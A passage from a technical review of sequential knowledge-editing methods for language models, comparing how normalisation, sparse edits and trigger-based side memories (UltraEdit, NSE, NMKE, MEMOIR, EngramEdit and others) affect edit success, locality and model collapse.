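4. It solves for one weight change that maps the keys to the normalised gradients, with their sign reversed and a scaling factor applied.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\Delta W = V H^T(HH^T + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $H$ are the original keys, the columns of $V$ are the scaled gradients, and $\lambda$ penalises large changes. UltraEdit does not require a subject, a sample of Wikipedia keys or a repeated search for a target value. It takes about 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

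RLEdit passes the normalised vectors through a second network before solving for the weight change. It trains that network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on whole sequences of edits, so the network learns to handle weights that earlier edits have changed. *More Edits, More Stable* introduced StableEdit, which refines UltraEdit by warming up the statistics before the main sequence and normalising the gradient's entries jointly (full whitening) to account for how they vary together.

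*More Edits, More Stable* also offers a theory of why normalisation works. Gradients from different edits share a component, and subtracting the mean removes most of it. What remains is specific to each edit, so the weight changes for unrelated edits become nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). They then push less in a common direction, which limits how quickly superimposed noise grows. The theory also bounds the expected size of each change. If every change has a norm of at most $b$ and the changes are exactly orthogonal, the norm of their sum after $n$ steps is at most $b\sqrt{n}$, which grows more slowly than $n$.

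Measurements on GPT-J agree with this account. The similarity between successive weight changes stayed close to zero with normalisation but moved well away from zero without it. On Llama-3-8B, the size of each change stayed bounded with UltraEdit and StableEdit but rose steadily with AlphaEdit.

Part of the theory assumes that the true gradient statistics drift less and less as editing proceeds, which is hard to check. The supporting evidence is that the running estimates stabilize, but a running average stabilizes almost automatically because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total.

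The main ablation is also weaker evidence than it seems. After about 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral-7B, StableEdit's efficacy was 78.9% with normalisation and 39.1% without. *More Edits, More Stable* describes this as a dramatic collapse, but the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its other scores were nearly identical to those of the version without normalisation. The model edited without normalisation had not collapsed, because its weight changes were too small for the edits to work. A fairer test would increase that version's learning rate until its weight changes were as large as those made with normalisation.

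Normalisation alone is not enough either. MEND and MALMEN, an extension of MEND to large batches, both use it. After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, MEND's efficacy was 0% and MALMEN's was 3.9%, compared with 90.1% for UltraEdit. They probably scored so low because their editing networks learned only from the original model.

### Why early edits help later ones

Earlier edits normally make later ones harder, but with lifelong normalisation they can make later ones easier. *More Edits, More Stable* compared a model given a sequence of 20,000 edits with a model given only the second half. The second-half edits worked better in the model that had also received the first half.

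The "more edits, more stable" effect seems to come from the editor having better statistics, not from the model getting sturdier as its weights change. A variant of StableEdit used 100 warm-up examples only to update the running mean and standard deviation, not to edit the model, and its scores differed from the full method's by only 0.5 points on average. Warm-up data from an unrelated medical dataset worked nearly as well as data from the test set.

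Better statistics also help when the type of edit changes. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers made 20,000 edits from one dataset and then switched to 400 from zsRE. StableEdit, with a warm-up on zsRE, had 89.5% efficacy on the new edits, compared with 79.1% for UltraEdit.

### Runs of up to two million edits

Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench, a test set of more than two million edits from Wikidata, and report that UltraEdit can make two million edits while maintaining high accuracy. *More Edits, More Stable* repeated the test at this scale on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Editing scores for UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit all stayed fairly steady between 50,000 and two million edits.

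*More Edits, More Stable* tests general ability with GLUE only up to 30,000 edits. The steady scores at two million edits measure the editing itself, so they don't show whether the rest of the model is intact at that scale.

The locality scores in these tests also need careful interpretation. On UltraEditBench, Llama-3-8B answered 27.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and 68.7% after 20,000 UltraEdit edits. A perfectly local method would have left the score at 27.2%, so the increase shows that the edits changed answers to questions outside their scope. The edits may have taught the model the format of the answers, which would help with any question of the same kind.

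The two papers disagree about UltraEdit. Gu and colleagues write that it avoids collapse, but *More Edits, More Stable* found that its scores on Qwen2.5-7B dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits. It did not fail completely, since its efficacy ended at 62.7%, about twice the unedited model's 31.0%. StableEdit ended higher, at 69.2%, but after 20,000 zsRE edits to the same model, UltraEdit was ahead by 82.0% to 80.4%.

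They also disagree about which part of the normalisation matters. Gu and colleagues consider it crucial to normalise keys and gradients together, and argue that this stands in for the key covariance in MEMIT. In UltraEdit's formula, though, the normalised key only affects how strongly each edit counts. Removing that factor from StableEdit's version changed scores by an average of 0.5 points. Nearly all the benefit seems to come from normalising the gradients.

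All the large-scale comparisons in *More Edits, More Stable* used 100 edits per step, so two million edits amount to 20,000 weight changes. AlphaEdit with Norm-Anchor Scaling made about as many when editing one fact at a time. Smaller steps can be much harder, since RLEdit scored zero with single edits.

### Does density cause collapse?

Making dense edits does not by itself cause early collapse. The projections in REVIVE and SPHERE mix the entries of a weight change and generally leave few of them at zero. UltraEdit's changes are also dense because, like MEMIT, it adds up products of a column and a row. Llama-3-8B kept most of its general ability through 10,000 edits with REVIVE, 15,000 with SPHERE and 30,000 with UltraEdit.

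Making edits sparser does not reliably prevent collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models edited with RECT, which drops the smallest entries of each weight change, collapsed as early as those edited with MEMIT. RECT still changes many entries, so a stricter limit might work better, but a single edit with the much sparser KN was enough to wreck a model.

Protecting a direction can require a denser edit, as the one-entry example showed. For a weight change to have no effect on a protected input direction, each of its rows must be at right angles to that direction. A row with only one non-zero entry can't meet this condition unless the direction has a zero in the same place. With $k$ protected directions, a changed row generally needs more than $k$ non-zero entries. An edit confined to a few entries usually can't avoid the dominant directions, so it has to be small enough to do little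 harm there, or apply only to certain inputs.

Supporters of sparse editing can reasonably reply that dense edits last only with extra protection, and even then do damage. After 10,000 edits with REVIVE, Llama-3-8B kept an average of 86.3% of its performance on the general tasks. With MEMIT and REVIVE, its locality score fell from 89.7 to 62.2 after 10,000 edits and to 56.9 after 20,000. A broken model scores 50.

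Stronger protection still involves a trade-off between locality and generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share of the energy from 10% to 30%, locality improved from 62.2 to 71.9, but generalisation dropped from 84.6 to 67.6.

This reply replaces the original premise, that dense edits cause collapse, with the claim that they leave lasting damage. It still needs evidence that density is responsible for that damage. The loss of general ability varies widely among dense methods. With the modified MEMIT, Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell only two points between the first thousand edits and the ten-thousandth. DeltaEdit improved locality by separating the outputs of different edits, without making the edits sparse.

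A sparse method that kept both locality and generalisation high would support the reply more strongly. NSE, which confines each change to selected neurons, did not do this in Zhang and colleagues' tests. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its locality was 86.1, close to the unedited model's, but its generalisation was only 44.4. When REVIVE raised generalisation to 92.3, locality fell to 65.7. The high locality may therefore have come largely from edits that did not take effect.

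## What makes an edit sparse

A sparse edit changes only a small fraction of the units it could change, but methods define those units differently. They can be entries of the weight matrix, neurons that feed into it, coordinates of the value that the edit writes, or features learned by a separate network. An edit can be sparse in one of these senses and dense in another, so a result about editing a few neurons may not apply to editing a few features.

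### Entries, neurons, coordinates and features

In the most literal sense, a sparse edit changes only some of the numbers in the weight matrix, in no particular pattern.

A neuron in an MLP is one entry of the key, together with the column of the output matrix that this entry multiplies. An edit confined to a few neurons changes a few whole columns.

A sparse value change leaves whole rows of the weight matrix unchanged, because each zero coordinate in the value change makes the corresponding row of the weight change zero. The edit can still involve every neuron.

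A feature is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and most directions have nonzero values in many coordinates. For example, moving a two-dimensional vector along the feature $(0.6, 0.8)$ changes both coordinates but involves only one feature. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network, such as the transcoder in SCAN.

### Edits on separate neurons

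Suppose that an output matrix has four neurons. Fact A activates the first two and fact B the last two:

$$k_A = (1, 1, 0, 0), \qquad k_B = (0, 0, 1, 1)$$

A's value should change by $(2, 0)$ and B's by $(0, 2)$. Splitting each change equally between the active neurons gives

$$\Delta W_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

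Each edit's key is zero in the columns that the other edit changes, so within this matrix neither edit can interfere with the other, regardless of their size or order.

A new fact C has the key $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, which shares one neuron with A and one with B. C's value should change by $(2, 2)$. The edit can use both of C's neurons or only neuron 3.

| Edit to C | Shift in A's output | Shift in B's output | Squared norm of the edit |
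|---|---|---|---|
| On neurons 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| On neuron 3 only | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 8 |

The sparser edit leaves A undamaged but doubles the damage to B, and it is a larger change overall. Editing fewer neurons helps only if other facts rarely depend on them.

Edits to different neurons can still interfere. If A's key were $(1, 1, 0.2, 0)$, the edit to B would shift A's output by $(0, 0.2)$, even though the two edits change different columns. To fully protect A, its key must be zero on every neuron that B's edit changes. Few real keys meet this condition, because the activation functions in most current models rarely output exactly zero.

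### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons. Three features can each have their own neuron, but six must share, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. In a plane, for example, three features can be at most 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −0.5, so strengthening one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the other two by 0.5.

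A change to a few neurons can therefore still affect many concepts, which is an objection to neuron-level editing. Some indirect evidence for this comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared the keys of 128 facts in the last layer of Llama-3-8B. The angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening, which rescales the keys by $C^{-1/2}$ to even out the directions ordinary keys use most. Without whitening, the keys showed no tendency to be at right angles. Neurons are the axes of the unwhitened space, so they are probably a poor basis for separating facts.

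The number of neurons an edit changes is clearly a poor guide to the damage it can do. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues looked for neurons that helped Llama-2-7B answer both biology and chemistry questions, and switched off the ten most important. Accuracy on college biology fell from 37.5% to 4.2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model began to produce brackets and corrupted symbols. Switching off ten neurons specific to a single task lowered accuracy by about 2 points in biology and 14 in high-school chemistry. Switching a neuron off is harsher than editing it, but the single KN edit that wrecked a model fits the same pattern.

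Supporters of feature-level editing can accept the objection, since it applies to neurons. Liu and colleagues say that each transcoder feature in SCAN represents a distinct concept, which reduces interference from polysemantic neurons. Hu and colleagues also suggest splitting knowledge into components and editing those. But features in superposition still overlap, so changing one can affect others.

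### RECT keeps the largest relative changes

Gu and colleagues designed RECT after noticing that most entries of an edit barely change. In 100 single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, only 20% of the entries moved by more than 7.7% of their original value. RECT calculates the relative change of every entry,

$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

then keeps the largest 40% and sets the rest of the weight change to zero. On GPT-2 XL, where ROME alters 10.24 million weights, a RECT edit still alters about 4.1 million.

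At this setting, edits kept over 94% of their efficacy and generalisation, and locality improved. Keeping only 20% of the entries weakened the edits. Keeping a random 40% gave worse editing scores than RECT, so relative change helps identify the entries an edit needs. The edited models did better on most general tasks, including summarisation and question answering, but not consistently on sentiment analysis. Gu and colleagues left longer sequences of edits to later work.

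In tests of those longer sequences by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B collapsed as early with RECT as with MEMIT. On GPT-J, efficacy after 10,000 zsRE edits was 23.6% with RECT and 0.1% with MEMIT, compared with 26.5% for the unedited model. RECT therefore damaged GPT-J less than MEMIT did, but its edits didn't work.

One likely reason is that many sparse edits add up to a dense change. If each edit changed an independent 40% of the entries, ten edits would change 99.4% of them. The entries RECT changes probably overlap more than independent edits would, because dividing by the original weight favours entries that started near zero. Even so, thousands of edits can change most of the matrix.

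Deleting entries can also undo some of an edit's protection for ordinary keys. ROME and MEMIT choose all the entries together so that their effects on these keys partly cancel. Setting 60% of the entries to zero afterwards disrupts this cancellation.

### NSE picks the most active neurons

NSE chooses its neurons before solving for the weight change, which avoids the problem of deleting entries afterwards. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, rank the neurons by the absolute size of their activation. They then take the smallest set $I$ that accounts for 80% of the total:

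$$\sum_{i \in I} |k_i| \;\ge\; 0.8 \sum_i |k_i|$$

NSE solves MEMIT's optimization problem for those columns only. The rule selects neurons that together account for a fixed share of the activation, so the number selected varies. If activations followed a bell curve centred on zero, the rule would select about half the neurons. It would select fewer if a small number of neurons had very strong activations.

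NSE differs from MEMIT in several other ways. It calculates target values with the model's original weights, which keeps earlier edits from inflating later targets. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to those it protects. NSE repeats an edit if the fact's output is still far from its target, but skips the fact if the gap exceeds an upper limit.

The combination works well over moderately long sequences of edits. Llama-3-8B stayed close to its original scores on six general tasks, including MMLU, through 3,000 edits. With ROME and MEMIT, the same scores collapsed after 1,000 to 2,000 edits.

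Jiang and colleagues also removed NSE's components one at a time. The table gives CounterFact scores under the lenient rule after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Without neuron selection, NSE edits every neuron.

| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Full NSE | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 |
| | Without neuron selection | 96.0 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| | Targets from current weights | 98.9 | 91.2 | 76.6 |
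| GPT-2 XL | Full NSE | 96.8 | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| | Without neuron selection | 96.3 | 85.1 | 73.1 |
| | Targets from current weights | 96.9 | 90.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-J | Full NSE | 99.6 | 91.9 | 79.0 |
| | Without neuron selection | 99.5 | 91.5 | 79.1 |
| | Targets from current weights | 99.7 | 95.0 | 74.0 |

Removing the sparsity lowers generalisation by at most 2.6 points and leaves locality the same or slightly better. Calculating targets with the current weights instead of the original ones lowers locality by 5 to 11 points and makes GPT-2 XL's text much more repetitive. On these scores, most of the protection therefore seems to come from using the original weights, though the ablation did not cover the general tasks.

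A test of different thresholds supports this reading. Jiang and colleagues raised the required share of activation from 10% to 90% on Llama-3-8B, with 200 edits per batch. The overlap between the neurons that different edits used rose from 0.14 to 0.41. Locality also rose, from 87.3 to 89.0, and efficacy rose by 2 points. Locality should have fallen if separate neurons were protecting other facts.

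In longer runs, many of NSE's edits fail, which helps to explain its high locality. Zhang and colleagues used it to make 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, and its efficacy was only 45.6%, compared with 35.7% for the unedited model. The rule for skipping difficult facts may contribute to the failures, because the gap between a fact's output and its target could exceed the rule's limit more often as the edited weights drift from the originals.

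### NMKE masks neurons by their effect on the answer

NMKE, the method from *Edit Less, Achieve More*, measures each neuron's influence on the answer directly, because a strongly active neuron may have little influence. For each prompt in the batch, it amplifies one neuron's contribution at a time and records how much the log-probability of the target answer rises. This gives each neuron an importance score for each prompt.

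NMKE uses these scores to select two groups of neurons. General neurons have positive scores on many prompts, and specific neurons have a very high score on at least one. NMKE selects more neurons for each group when importance is spread more evenly across neurons, as measured by entropy. It then calculates an AlphaEdit weight change and sets the columns of that change to zero for all unselected neurons.

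NMKE's edits are mildly sparse. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it selects roughly 6,072 to 7,320 of the 14,336 neurons in each of the five edited layers, or 42% to 51%. An edit changes about 25 to 30 million weights per layer, which adds up to less than 2% of the model's weights.

The results are nonetheless much better than AlphaEdit's. The table shows percentage scores after zsRE edits made one at a time to the same model. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs.

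| Edits | Method | Efficacy | Locality | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | AlphaEdit | 17 | 2 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | NMKE | 92 | 68 | 59 | 64 | 26 |
| 5,000 | AlphaEdit | 2 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| | NMKE | 86 | 59 | 53 | 40 | 24 |

NMKE postpones collapse but does not stop the decline, since the arithmetic score fell from 64% to 40% over the last 2,000 edits. The mask also lowers efficacy slightly at first, to 93% after ten edits, compared with 99% for AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL, where AlphaEdit's editing scores held up through 2,000 edits, the two methods differed by only a few points.

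The most direct test of sparsity replaces the mask with a soft version, which scales each neuron's change by its importance instead of setting some changes to zero. The resulting edits are dense. After 1,000 edits, efficacy was about the same with either mask, but locality was 67% with the soft mask and 77% with the hard one. By 2,000 edits, the soft mask's efficacy had fallen to 72% and its locality to 19%, compared with 94% and 74% for the hard mask. (The hard mask's 2,000-edit scores match those for 1,500 edits in the main results, so the label may be wrong. The gap is large either way.)

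This is better evidence for sparsity than anything in the NSE experiments. But there was no comparison with a random mask of the same size, so the number of weights left unchanged may matter more than which weights were selected.

### Sparse Target Optimization shrinks small coordinates

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, apply sparsity at an earlier step, the search for the target value. Their method, Sparse Target Optimization (STO), adds a penalty to MEMIT's search:

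$$\mathcal{L}_{STO}(v) = \mathcal{L}_{MEMIT}(v) + \lambda_1\|v - Wk\|_1$$

The last term adds up the absolute sizes of the coordinates of the value change. It pushes small coordinates towards zero about as hard as large ones, whereas a penalty on their squares would push small ones less. Coordinates that contribute little to the new answer therefore tend to shrink most.

The motivation comes from how two edits combine. Write edit $a$ as $r_a v_a^T$, where $r_a$ is its value change and $v_a$ is the row calculated from its key. The entry-by-entry product of two edits, added up over the matrix, is then

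$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle = (r_a \cdot r_b)(v_a \cdot v_b)$$

If the value changes use different coordinates, the first factor is zero and the edits cannot reinforce or cancel each other. DeltaEdit reduces this same overlap between outputs by making them orthogonal. STO does not address the second factor, so an unrelated key can trigger the edit as easily as before.

STO reduces the overlap. Across 500,000 pairs of edits, the average size of $r_a \cdot r_b$ fell from 541 to 251, while the targets produced the new answers almost as reliably. The largest coordinates kept their size, and the small ones shrank but rarely reached exactly zero, so STO's weight changes are still dense by a strict definition. Chen and colleagues note that sparse value changes can still overlap if they concentrate on the same coordinates.

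The STO experiments made 2,000 edits in one batch, so they do not directly test collapse over long sequences of edits. They measured how often the model's top prediction on unrelated inputs stayed the same, but included no general-ability benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CounterFact, the share of unchanged predictions rose from 41.9% with MEMIT to 70.0% with STO, and efficacy under a strict rule rose from 92.3% to 99.9%. RECT stayed within a percentage point of MEMIT on every measure, so the kinds of sparsity used by RECT and STO had very different effects on the same model.

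The next table shows how the strength of the penalty affected 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, again under the strict rule.

| Penalty $\lambda_1$ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Top prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MEMIT) | 75.0 | 43.3 | 62.9 |
| 0.0003 | 95.8 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| 0.0006 | 93.6 | 53.7 | 65.2 |
| 0.0009 | 87.6 | 46.3 | 67.1 |

A weak penalty makes the edits far more successful but barely protects unrelated predictions. Strengthening it protects more of them but makes the edits less successful. The same trade-off appeared with REVIVE, which makes dense edits.

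STO also helps with larger batches, but it does not prevent severe damage. After 10,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one batch, STO's efficacy was 59.0%, compared with 5.7% for MEMIT. With STO, the model's top prediction on unrelated inputs stayed the same only 19.7% of the time.

### Sparsity or smaller changes

Setting part of an edit to zero also makes the edit smaller, and size affects collapse whether or not an edit is sparse. Gu and colleagues give the smaller weight change as a reason RECT preserves general abilities. In layer 8, NMKE moved the weights less than half as far as AlphaEdit did. NMKE's advantage could therefore come from limiting the matrix's growth, as Norm-Anchor Scaling does with dense edits.

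STO has the same problem, because shrinking many coordinates also shortens the value change. Chen and colleagues argue that size alone cannot explain their results, since MEMIT already penalises the length of the value change and strengthening that penalty makes performance worse. That would be evidence for sparsity, but they report no scores for the stronger penalty.

A fair test would compare each sparse edit with a dense edit of the same norm and efficacy, over a long sequence of edits. If the dense edits lasted just as long, the benefit would come from the edits' norm rather than their sparsity. For NMKE, the test would also include a random mask that keeps the same number of neurons. If the random mask did as well as NMKE's, the choice of neurons would not matter.

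The NMKE results suggest that sparser edits are not always better. When Liu and colleagues edited only the neurons that belonged to both the general and the specific group, locality after 1,000 edits rose from 77% to 84%, but efficacy fell from 95% to 72%. Some of the gain in locality may come from edits that did not work.

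## Edits stored beside the weights and switched on by a trigger

Sparsity and triggers are both meant to leave unrelated knowledge alone. Sparsity limits how much of a model an edit changes, while a trigger limits which prompts the edit acts on, so a method can have either without the other. RECT's edits are sparse but act on every prompt that passes through the edited matrix. GRACE uses a trigger to replace a whole vector inside the model on some prompts and does nothing on the rest.

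Any such method, including SCAN, preserves general ability on prompts that don't activate the trigger, because the edits stay off, no matter how many are stored or how dense they are. The trigger can still fire on the wrong prompts or miss the right ones, and the stored edits can still damage one another.

### GRACE, MELO and WISE

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) attaches a table to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key (the vector that entered the layer on the edited prompt), a value to output instead, and a radius. On a new prompt, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the layer's input falls within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual. When a new edit lands near an existing key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. When the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance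 between the keys. GRACE needed only 137 keys to store 1,000 zsRE edits to T5, a small question-answering model.

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stores low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to the weights. Each batch of edits has its own adapter block, and an index of clusters, again with radii, selects the block to use. Later batches can't overwrite earlier blocks, but when two edits with different answers fall close together, MELO shrinks the older cluster and deletes from the index any edits left outside it.

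Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy one output matrix $W$ and edit only the copy $W'$. For a prompt with key $k$, the trigger measures how far the copy would move the layer's output:

$$\Delta = \|(W' - W)\,k\|$$

WISE uses the copy if $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold, set to the smallest $\Delta$ among the edited prompts. Training pushes $\Delta$ up on edited prompts and down on unrelated ones. However, all the edits share one matrix, and the trigger does not stop them from interfering with each other. On Llama-2-7B with zsRE, efficacy fell from 98% after one edit to 77% after 1,000, while locality stayed at 100%.

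### How MEMOIR stores and retrieves an edit

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, combine a trigger with sparse edits. MEMOIR adds a second matrix $W_m$, initially all zeros, next to one output matrix $W$. The layer then computes

$$W k + W_m\,(M \odot k)$$

where the mask $M$ is a list of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Entries of the key with a zero in the mask have no effect on the memory. An edit therefore trains only the columns of $W_m$ that its mask selects.

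A procedure called TopHash chooses the mask in three steps:

1. It averages the key over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the average key of 100 unrelated prompts.
2. It marks the largest entries of the result, 4,096 out of 14,336 on Llama-3-8B.
3. It moves the marks to other positions with a random shuffle, which is fixed in advance and the same for every prompt.

Suppose a key has six entries, $(0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0.3)$, and TopHash marks the two largest, entries 1 and 3. If the shuffle moves position 1 to 4 and position 3 to 6, the edit is written to columns 4 and 6. A rephrasing with the key $(0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3)$ leads to the same two columns. The largest entries are often the same across prompts, so without the shuffle, edits would keep overwriting the columns that matter most. When Wang and colleagues removed the shuffle, efficacy after 1,000 edits dropped from 94% to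 87%.

MEMOIR keeps the mask of every edit. For a new prompt, it computes a mask and finds the stored one that shares the most marked columns with it. If they share at least 40% of their marked columns, MEMOIR applies the stored mask to the prompt's key, so a rephrasing reads exactly the columns that the edit wrote to. Otherwise, the memory stays off.

MEMOIR's edits are only mildly sparse, and their columns overlap heavily. Each edit uses 29% of the matrix's columns. If those columns were chosen at random, two edits would share about 29% of their columns, and ten edits would together cover about 97% of the matrix. After 1,000 edits, the average column has been used in nearly 300 of them.

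### What the trigger and the mask each contribute

The table gives percentage scores for zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made one at a time.

| Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 84 | 77 | 56 |
| | 15,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GRACE | 1,000 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| | 15,000 | 99 | 28 | 100 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| | 15,000 | 43 | 41 | 100 |
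| MEMOIR | 1,000 | 94 | 85 | 100 |
| | 15,000 | 87 | 78 | 98 |

All three methods with a trigger keep locality near 100%, but they differ in how well they retain edits and apply them to rephrased prompts. GRACE stores its edits separately and retains nearly all of them, but they seldom apply to rephrased prompts. WISE's edits do apply to rephrased prompts, but they interfere with each other. MEMOIR does well at both retaining edits and applying them to rephrased prompts.

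To help separate the effect of the trigger from that of sparsity, Wang and colleagues switched off the matching step, so that every prompt used the memory through its own mask. After 1,000 edits, efficacy was still 94%, but generalisation was 77% rather than the 85% achieved with matching, and locality was 68% rather than 100%. Sparse masks alone therefore did not protect unrelated questions well. They seem to help mainly by keeping edits from overwriting one another, since marking too many columns caused overwriting and lowered the scores.

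These experiments measure locality, not general ability on benchmarks such as MMLU. High locality can also be misleading with a trigger, because a trigger that never fires has perfect locality. In a comparison by Jung and colleagues on zsRE, GRACE's locality was 100%, but its efficacy and generalisation were within a tenth of a point of the unedited model's.

### EngramEdit and exact lookup

Some recent models have a built-in store that suits this kind of editing. They look up a learned vector for every short run of tokens in the input (an n-gram) and feed it into the computation. LongCat-Flash-Lite holds 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in such vectors. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits facts by changing selected n-gram vectors and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

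One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If each word is one token, the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" looks up three n-grams at the end of the name: "Danielle Darrieux", "of Danielle Darrieux" and "tongue of Danielle Darrieux". A rephrasing may share only the first. EngramEdit therefore has the model write four rephrasings of its own and includes their n-grams in the edit. It searches for a change to the looked-up representation that produces the new answer in all the wordings, much as ROME searches for a target value. It then divides this change among the n-grams by solving

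$$\min_U\; \|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

The matrix $A$ records which wording uses which n-gram, and $B$ holds the change each wording needs. The rows of $U$ are the changes $u_j$ to the individual n-grams. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common n-grams, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them. EngramEdit stores the changes in a separate table, indexed by the exact tokens. The lookup is the trigger, so a change has no effect unless its n-gram appears in the text.

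After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, efficacy was 99.5% and generalisation 97.0%, under CounterFact's lenient rule. Locality was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its mean F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) on six general tasks, including MMLU. Paraphrase recognition declined most. Each task had only 100 questions, so small losses are hard to detect.

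EngramEdit's equation is probably not the main reason that general ability survived. Plain fine-tuning of the n-gram vectors at the end of the subject, which Cai and colleagues also tried, largely preserved the mean F1 too, although generalisation after 2,000 edits was only 59.1%. Both methods change only a few vectors, which the model never looks up for most text.

The edits also rarely interfered with each other. After 5,000 edits, only 285 of the 22,778 changed n-grams served more than one fact. Facts that shared an n-gram accounted for 48 of the 49 efficacy failures, although they made up less than 9% of the facts. This supports storing edits separately, as sparse edits to different neurons try to do. It doesn't show that sparsity would be enough without the lookup, because EngramEdit always uses both.

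### Narrow triggers, wide triggers and false firing

A trigger must be wide enough to catch rephrasings but narrow enough to ignore unrelated prompts. An edit to someone's birthplace, for example, should apply to every way of asking where they were born, but not to a question about their employer. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) treats deciding when an edit applies as a separate problem from writing the new fact.

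ALOE gives each edit its own gate inside an MLP layer. It trains the gates on rephrasings and on questions about the same subject with a different relation, then sets each gate's threshold to exclude even the most similar unrelated examples where possible. After 839 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gates opened to an average of 0.860 on the original prompts (1 is fully open) but only 0.057 on rephrasings. Across three models and three datasets, locality was at least 98.1%, while generalisation ranged from 21.7% to 47.2%. Without the threshold-setting step, generalisation rose slightly and locality fell by 96.5 points.

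EngramEdit's edits sometimes fail to switch on for rephrasings of the edited fact, and sometimes switch on for neighbouring facts. Only 2% of held-out rephrasings contained none of the fact's changed n-grams, but these accounted for half of all generalisation failures. The edited model also got 567 of 17,534 neighbouring facts wrong that it had previously got right. In 92% of these cases, the prompt contained at least one changed n-gram, usually from another edit.

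False firing becomes more likely as the store grows. If each stored edit wrongly matches a given prompt with independent probability $p$, all $n$ edits correctly stay off with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance of a false match per edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
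| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If each edit's test wrongly accepts one unrelated prompt in a thousand, then with 10,000 edits at least one would fire on almost every unrelated prompt. To keep false firing to 1% of these prompts, each edit's error rate must be about one in a million. Applying only the closest match, as MEMOIR does, limits the damage to one wrong edit but does not make false firing rarer, because the memory still switches on if any edit passes the threshold.

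MEMOIR's locality declines roughly as the formula predicts. It was 100% after 1,000 edits, 99% after 7,000 and 98% after 15,000. A false-match rate of 1.35 in a million would give 99.9%, 99.1% and 98.0%. The published scores are rounded, so the fit is only approximate. The true rate could also be higher, since a false match doesn't always change the answer.

The matches are not independent, either. If MEMOIR's masks were random, the overlap between two of them would almost always be within a few percentage points of 29%, well below the 40% threshold. False matches must therefore come from real similarities between prompts, such as a shared topic or question format. A prompt that resembles one edit often resembles several, so false matches tend to cluster on the same prompts and, for a given $p$, affect fewer prompts than the formula predicts.

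Several designs avoid running a separate similarity test for every edit:

- EngramEdit looks up only the n-grams that occur in the prompt, so the number of lookups depends on the prompt's length. More edits still mean more changed n-grams for unrelated text to hit, though long and rare ones seldom come up.
- WISE runs one test for all the edits together. Its weakness is the shared threshold, because a single edit with a low score widens the trigger for everything.
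- LightEdit retrieves a short list of stored facts, and a second model then judges whether each is relevant to the question. If none passes, the unedited model answers. The number of judgements depends on the length of the list, although a larger store will fill that list with closer lookalikes. Jung and colleagues report 81.4% generalisation and 97.8% locality on CounterFact.

GRACE compares each prompt with every key. It can keep $p$ very low by using small radii, but then it misses most rephrasings.

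### Storage and added time

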